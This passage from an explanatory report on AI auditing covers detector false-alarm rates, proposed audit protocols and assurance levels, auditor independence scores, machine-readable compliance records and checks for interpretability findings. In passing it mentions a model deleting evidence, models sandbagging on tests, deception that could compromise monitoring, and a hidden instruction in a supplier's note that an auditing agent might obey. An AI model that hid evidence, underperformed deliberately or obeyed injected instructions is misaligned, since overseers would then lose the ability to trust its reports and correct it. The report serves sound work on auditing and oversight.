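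A second test can help in a similar way. If the regulator retests the 585 flagged models with another method that has the same error rates, about 81 flawed and 25 clean models will fail again, so 76% of the models that fail both tests are flawed. But this works only if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same harmless quirk, the second failure adds little evidence.

These calculations all require a measured false-alarm rate. *AuditBench* can't provide one, because all of its models had a planted behaviour. The UK experiment's main round included only three honest models, and the auditors initially flagged all of them. By the rule of three, a tester would need to check about 60 clean models without a false alarm to support a rate below 5%, and about 600 to support one below 0.5%. The clean models should also resemble the ones auditors will examine, including in their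 harmless oddities.

### A lead, corroboration or proof?

The evidence best supports using internal findings as leads. When the sparse autoencoder pointed to AI regulation, the agent asked the model about it, and the model's biased answers became the evidence. A false lead takes up some of the auditor's time, so even a detector with many false alarms can be worth using if the follow-up test is quick.

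It is less clear that auditors need internal methods to find leads. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four from a description of the behaviour alone. Their method, which relies on editing prompts, cost about $1 to $2 per investigation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, cites their work and describes making mechanistic tools clearly useful to AI agents that investigate models as an open challenge.

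An internal finding can also corroborate other evidence. If the bank's model refuses more applicants when only the postcode changes, patching could support that result by showing that a component carrying postcode information affects those refusals. The change in refusals would justify action by itself, but the patching result might help the bank decide what to fix. For Mythos Preview, the autoencoder's description fits the deletion of evidence, but its descriptions often contain false statements, so this one is weak support for any particular motive.

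These experiments do not justify treating an internal finding as proof. An alarm alone can't prove that a model is flawed while nobody knows how often the detector flags clean models. The lack of an alarm doesn't prove that a model is safe either. In the regulator's example, only about 0.1% of the models the detector clears are flawed, but that figure assumes it catches 90 of the 100 flawed models, and researchers have mostly measured detection on flaws they planted themselves.

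## What standard audit protocols have been proposed?

From 2028, auditors of large AI developers in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the state's Act does not identify any. Several groups have drafted protocols that could help fill this gap. An audit protocol sets out in advance what the auditor does, which records they keep and how they report the result, so that two auditors examining the same system work in comparable ways. The drafts address different weaknesses, and an auditor could use several of them together.

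### What a certified management system shows

Two published international standards cover part of AI auditing. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify those management systems.

Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* that under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation works down from a general policy to specific checks. The bank in the running example might start with a policy against discrimination and identify the risk that its credit model treats women worse than men. It would then choose a remedy, such as giving some training records more weight, and measure the error gap between women and men after each retraining. A certification auditor could check that the bank has these steps in place, that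 staff follow them and that someone acts when a check fails.

This evidence is useful because a bank without such a process might find a fault only by luck. But even if the bank held the certificate, version 4.2 of its model could wrongly refuse many applicants if the bank had set a loose limit or had never tested the relevant group. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues therefore treat certification as evidence of how an organisation governs its AI, not as the technical evidence that Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act require.

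*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes a machine-readable licence for each use of an AI system. The licence would depend on five scores: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The proposal is a blueprint, and its formula needs revision. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but the rule approves a system only if every score is high enough, so taken literally it would reject a system whose risk is too low.

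ISO/IEC 42006 applies to certifiers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) says the standard covers their impartiality, but not whether their own AI tools share faults with the audited system or whether someone could have altered the records.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit of a leading AI developer to state how far readers can rely on it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

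| Level | Time and access | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Runs private tests, tries some attacks, interviews key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out; hidden systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
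| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, records of computing use, staff from several teams | Repeats some of the developer's tests; looks for sandbagging; checks that the tested model is the one in use | Faults in anything not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data and internal safety messages | Monitors continuously, reviews major decisions as they happen, studies the models' internals | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
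| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and short-notice site inspections | Several separate teams verify the hardware and the records | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose an auditor examines the developer of the hacking model, which completed 31 of 100 tasks, below the cut-off of 50. At AAL-1, the auditor could run a different set of hacking tasks and see whether the model does much better. At AAL-2, the auditor could also rerun some of the original 100 tasks, confirm from internal records that staff applied the cut-off, and check that the public is using the version that was tested.

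Neither level would reliably reveal a more capable model that the developer uses only internally. An auditor could therefore judge the whole company by its most visible or best-behaved system, an error Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". AAL-3 is meant to prevent this by giving the auditor access to every model and a full account of the company's computing power.

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading models and that the few most advanced companies reach AAL-2 soon. Interpretability has only a supporting role at AAL-2, where auditors use access to a model's internals to look for sandbagging. AAL-3 calls for "comprehensive interpretability research". In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, auditors with probes still flagged honest models as sandbagging, so this part of AAL-3 would need better methods as well as more access.

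The proposed workflow starts with agreeing the scope and access, followed by gathering and analysing evidence, verifying it, reporting, and continued monitoring. The auditor records the questions, metrics and success criteria before seeing any results. The auditor also chooses the methods and can widen the inquiry if they find something suspicious. The company can correct factual errors in a draft at set points, and its objections are kept on file with the auditor's replies. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference.

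Because an accurate report can become misleading within weeks, each conclusion also lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and lapses if they change materially. An auditor might review the company's governance once or twice a year and each major release as it happens, while software continuously monitors the model's behaviour for changes.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. It would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, powers that go well beyond California's register of auditors. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Governments would approve its standards, and people from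 outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board seats so that neither industry could easily control it.

### Scoring the auditor's independence

An auditor with no financial tie to a company can still miss the same problems the company misses. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check invoices, and the auditor checks that agent's work with another agent built on the same language model. A trick that gets past the first agent will probably work on the auditor's agent too.

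Ghanem and Al-Bander give each audit three scores from 0 to 3. The principal score depends on who controls the auditor. The substrate score depends on which technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, including the model family, safeguards, tools and hosting. The evidence score depends on who could have altered the records without detection.

| Score | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
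|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the audited company pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
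| 3 | An auditor appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, or fixed rules that anyone can rerun | Records made inside hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because one weak point is enough for someone to get an undeserved clean report. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get a grade of 0 if it relied on the same model as the agent it audited.

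Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an agent that compares invoices with orders and delivery receipts and flags any mismatch. An internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family repeat the comparison, using the provider's logs. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the grade is 0. If a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction to ignore a mismatch, the second agent may well obey it too. If an operator rewrites the log, the team cannot tell.

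In the better arrangement, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and fixed matching rules, and the agent runs on hardware that signs its records. The scores rise to 2, 3 and 3. The rules always catch a duplicate invoice, and a rewritten log fails a mathematical check. The grade is still only 2 because the audited company pays the firm.

To reach these scores, the auditor:

1. lists the components, permissions and tools of the audited agent and of any auditing agent
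2. maps who pays, hosts and can instruct each party
3. compares the technical components of the two sides
4. grades every record on which the opinion will rest
5. tests the agent's behaviour against a declared list of threats
6. has a named person, never an AI system, decide on the opinion
7. publishes the three scores with the opinion.

The substrate score cannot exceed 1 if either side's components are undisclosed. The auditor must also state what each important record covers and leaves out, because even a perfectly secure copy of a log can be incomplete.

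A standard formula from survey sampling shows why adding more AI auditors may not help. If n auditors make mistakes with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.3.

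They also calculate how many faults each arrangement would reveal, but the inputs are assumptions. They assume that 90% of the faults missed by an auditing agent from the same family are missed for a shared reason, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Such an agent would catch 9.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, so the team would report 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the missed faults that leave a trace in its logs. Other plausible inputs give figures from 2.0% to 15.7%.

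The same model shows a problem with using the grades as pass marks. Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest that audits of high-risk systems should get at least 2 on all three scores. By their calculation, an internal team with excellent technology (scores of 1, 3 and 3) would fail that minimum despite reporting at least 51.6% of every kind of fault, while an audit that just meets it reports as little as 45.8%. They accept that the minimums are placeholders and want auditors to publish all three scores as well as the grade.

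### Compliance records that software can read

Many companies write their compliance documents by hand, separately from the code that trains the model, so the documents soon go out of date. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues want training software to produce compliance evidence as it runs. They adapt the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Cloud companies use OSCAL to show US federal agencies that their services meet security requirements. An OSCAL file can hold the list of checks, the plan for running them, the results and the faults that still need fixing.

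For AI, they add 16 properties to each check:

- The metric, the comparison (such as "at least"), the threshold and the severity define the test.
- The phase of the system's life, the response to a failure, the method of evaluation, the time window and the target (a system, data set or model) define when and how to run it.
- Four links connect the test to a risk, a remedy, a policy and an objective.
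- The last three properties hold the criterion for accepting any remaining risk, the justification for the threshold and a record of consultation with affected groups.

The bank could write a test that requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's, cite the American four-fifths rule as the justification, and set the software to stop training if the test fails. A supervisor could trace a failed test to the policy behind it.

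Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the format on a simple credit model trained on 1,000 public German loan records. One of five checks failed because the ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The software recorded a risk and opened a task to fix it. After the data were reweighted for gender, the model's predictions differed by only 1.2 percentage points between the sexes, and its accuracy was 79.5%. The age problem remained, but neither of the two checks run after training measured it. A supervisor who read only those two results would see that both checks passed, although the file would still contain the open task.

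The trial also shows that the record format alone does not prevent mistakes. The paper gives the gender ratio in the training data as 0.818 in one place, which passes the 0.80 threshold, and as 0.787 in another, which fails it. The reported group rates, 27.68% and 35.16%, give 0.787. Software could be written to catch such contradictions.

In the other trial, the software ran a published model that identifies 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. It recorded the computing environment and an inventory of the software used, and produced 37 results for different patient groups, though the paper does not list the scores. This at least suggests that a hospital could document a model it had not trained. The paper discloses that its lead author founded the company that maintains the software.

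A mechanistic finding would fit the format, with a circuit's faithfulness as the metric. The threshold would be hard to justify, because reasonable ways of measuring faithfulness can give the same circuit very different scores.

### Checks for mechanistic findings

Lan and colleagues propose a way to develop such justifications. Their tables match common mistakes in mechanistic research with checks that an auditor could apply. Several go beyond the precautions for individual methods:

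| Pitfall | Check |
|---|---|
| The explanation fits the chosen examples but fails on others | Test it on altered inputs and on data kept back from the analysis |
| The researchers show only favourable cases | Use random or complete data and report the failures |
| The method finds a convincing explanation where there is nothing to find | Run it on a model with random weights and confirm that the result gets worse |
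| Other components take over when the analyst disables one | Disable several, in different combinations |
| A sparse autoencoder finds different features each time someone trains it | Train it several times and see which features recur |
| The result depends on the wording or format of the prompts | Repeat it with other templates, data and random seeds |

The random-weights check is especially useful because auditors can run it without knowing the right answer. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that automatic labelling can produce sensible-looking features even for an untrained model.

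They illustrate an audit with an invented medical study. In the study, a language model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks "urgent". The researchers claim to have used activation patching to find the components responsible for this label. The auditors fix the model version, data and random seeds, check that the altered descriptions still read naturally, and reproduce the main results on new prompts. The auditors then notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent".

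Suppose, for example, that a model's raw scores are 2 for "urgent", 3 for "not urgent" and 4 for an irrelevant word. Converting these scores to probabilities gives "urgent" 9%. If patching a component lowers the irrelevant word's score to 1 and changes nothing else, the probability of "urgent" rises to 24%. The component looks important, but "not urgent" still scores one point higher than "urgent".

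In the invented audit, the auditors measure the difference between the two labels and find that several components have little effect, or the opposite effect. They conclude that hospitals cannot rely on the study until the researchers redo it. Repeating the original analysis does not reveal the fault, because it uses the same poor metric.

Knowledge of such faults is often scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Lan and colleagues therefore propose a shared platform for continuous review, where researchers could post failed replications, corrections and partial results at any time and get credit for them. They would debate proposed guidelines on public pages, with links to the experiments for and against each one. Professional auditors could then adopt the guidelines that held up.

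The platform would also track what each claim depends on. If the bank's auditor reported that one component drives refusals, that claim might depend on a patching experiment, the experiment on a metric, and the metric on an earlier paper. If someone later refuted the paper, the platform would warn everyone following the claim. AI agents could help trace these dependencies, with people checking their work.

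Guidelines that anyone can revise at any time would be hard for regulators to use, because a company must know which rules it has to meet. An audit would have to cite the version of the guidelines from a specific date, much as it cites a fixed version of the model.

### Reporting how much a conclusion varies

Lan and colleagues propose steps for auditing a patching study, including a sensitivity analysis in which the auditor repeats the study with other metrics, prompts, corruptions and random seeds. A regulator could require every filing to report the results of this analysis.

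Suppose the bank's auditor lists 60 reasonable combinations of settings in advance. The software finds no circuit with 12 of them. With 36, the circuit points to missed payments as the main reason for refusals, and with the other 12 it points to short employment. The auditor would then have to report that 60% of the combinations support the conclusion, 20% contradict it and 20% find nothing. Without this duty, the auditor could run just one of the 36 and file a confident statement about missed payments that accurately described that run.

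A reporting duty would allow unstable findings, which Mahale's filability rule forbids. The supervisor could accept this one as a reason to test how missed payments affect decisions, but refuse to treat it as the bank's explanation of its model. The duty would be just as useful for behavioural tests. METR followed the same principle when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one.

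The company could try to inflate the figure by adding combinations that differ from a favourable one only in the random seed. If it added 40 of these and all agreed, support would rise from 36 of 60 to 76 of 100. A standards body or a second auditor should therefore choose the list, or at least approve it before anyone sees the results. The filing should also include a comparison with random circuits.

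Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring differences in human judgement by tracking whether auditors who receive the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Rerunning the software does not measure these differences.

### Cost and the shortage of auditors

A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold. That seems modest if an undetected fault could cause a disaster, but a $1 million audit would be out of proportion for many small lenders. Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for the leading developers and accept that a cheaper audit makes sense when a mistake would do less harm. OSCAL could reduce the cost of routine evidence, although Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give no cost figures for their trials.

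Even with more money, there would not immediately be enough competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting people at several levels, with specialist endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical analysis under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. This would suit a specialist in neural networks who knows little about auditing. Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a large pool of talent.

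Audit firms have far less money than the companies they examine, so fear of lawsuits could reduce the supply of audits by leading firms to turn down the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as this does not leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability.

AI agents could do some of the auditing, as they already do in experiments with planted flaws. But if most audit firms bought their agents from the same few companies, hiring more firms would add little independent checking.

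### When the audited company pays

Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor there still has an interest in keeping the client. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply in AI because there are so few leading developers. A firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its fees from each, and it would need at least seven to bring each client's share below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that firms could take on other kinds of work.

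Many experts also own shares in the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the audited company and require other team members to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the company could still do a narrow technical task.

These rules reduce the conflict, but the company still hires and pays the auditor. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the company to pay, and they wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top principal score only to auditors whom a third party appoints and pays, and they concede that such auditors barely exist. The auditors that Illinois requires would score 2, because each developer hires its own.

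### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to fear that an auditor will leak a model's weights or training methods. Companies already handle similar risks during mergers by having a small separate team study confidential files in a controlled environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing the same for AI audits, having auditors work on the developer's premises, and dividing the most sensitive material among different auditors. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

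The auditor's tests should also stay secret, so that the developer cannot train its next model on them. Secure hardware might run the tests on the developer's model without revealing the tests to the developer or the model to the auditor.

An audit that scores well for independence may create a new risk of leaks, because an auditor that avoids using the developer's own model may have to enter the developer's secrets into a competitor's product. The auditor could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, or use fixed rules where the task is simple enough.

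### The risk of fixing immature methods in rules

Once a score decides whether a company passes, the company will try to raise the score, whether or not this makes the system safer. Standards also take years to write, as the delayed European ones show, while AI systems change within months. If a regulator had required a particular circuit-discovery metric in 2023, it might now be enforcing a poor one.

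Brundage and colleagues reply that rules should fix the goals of an audit and leave the methods open to revision, as the PCAOB does in its general principles for financial auditors. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that the community can remove if they prove arbitrary. They argue that waiting is also risky, because the field may grow too large and varied to organise later. They also expect general approaches such as patching and steering to last, even if particular tools do not.

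That last prediction is uncertain because researchers already use newer tools, such as natural language autoencoders, that need different checks. But some checks apply to almost any tool. A regulator can ask whether the tool also finds something in a random model, whether the result holds on new data, and how much it changes with the settings. These checks would be safer to write into rules than any particular metric or threshold.

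### What people have tried so far

| Proposal | Use so far | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies can already get certified | Technical evidence about a particular model |
| Assurance levels | Early AAL-1 pilots | AAL-3, AAL-4 and the body to oversee auditors |
| Three independence scores | One company graded its own records | An independent audit of a working AI agent |
| OSCAL for AI | Demonstrations with public loan data and a published CT model | Language models and systems in everyday use |
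| Continuous review of mechanistic findings | An invented medical example | The platform, which has no users yet |

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol resembles an AAL-1 audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that, given enough investment, AAL-2 could be workable by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in public use.

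Certisyn, the company that tried the independence scores, sells verification services and gave its own published records 2 for principal and 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that their lowest principal score describes a company grading itself. Certisyn also tested its checking software on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms. By the rule of three, that supports a false-alarm rate below about 5%, but none of the cases involved auditing an AI agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose measuring how well such audits work by planting known faults in agents and counting how many each kind of auditor finds.
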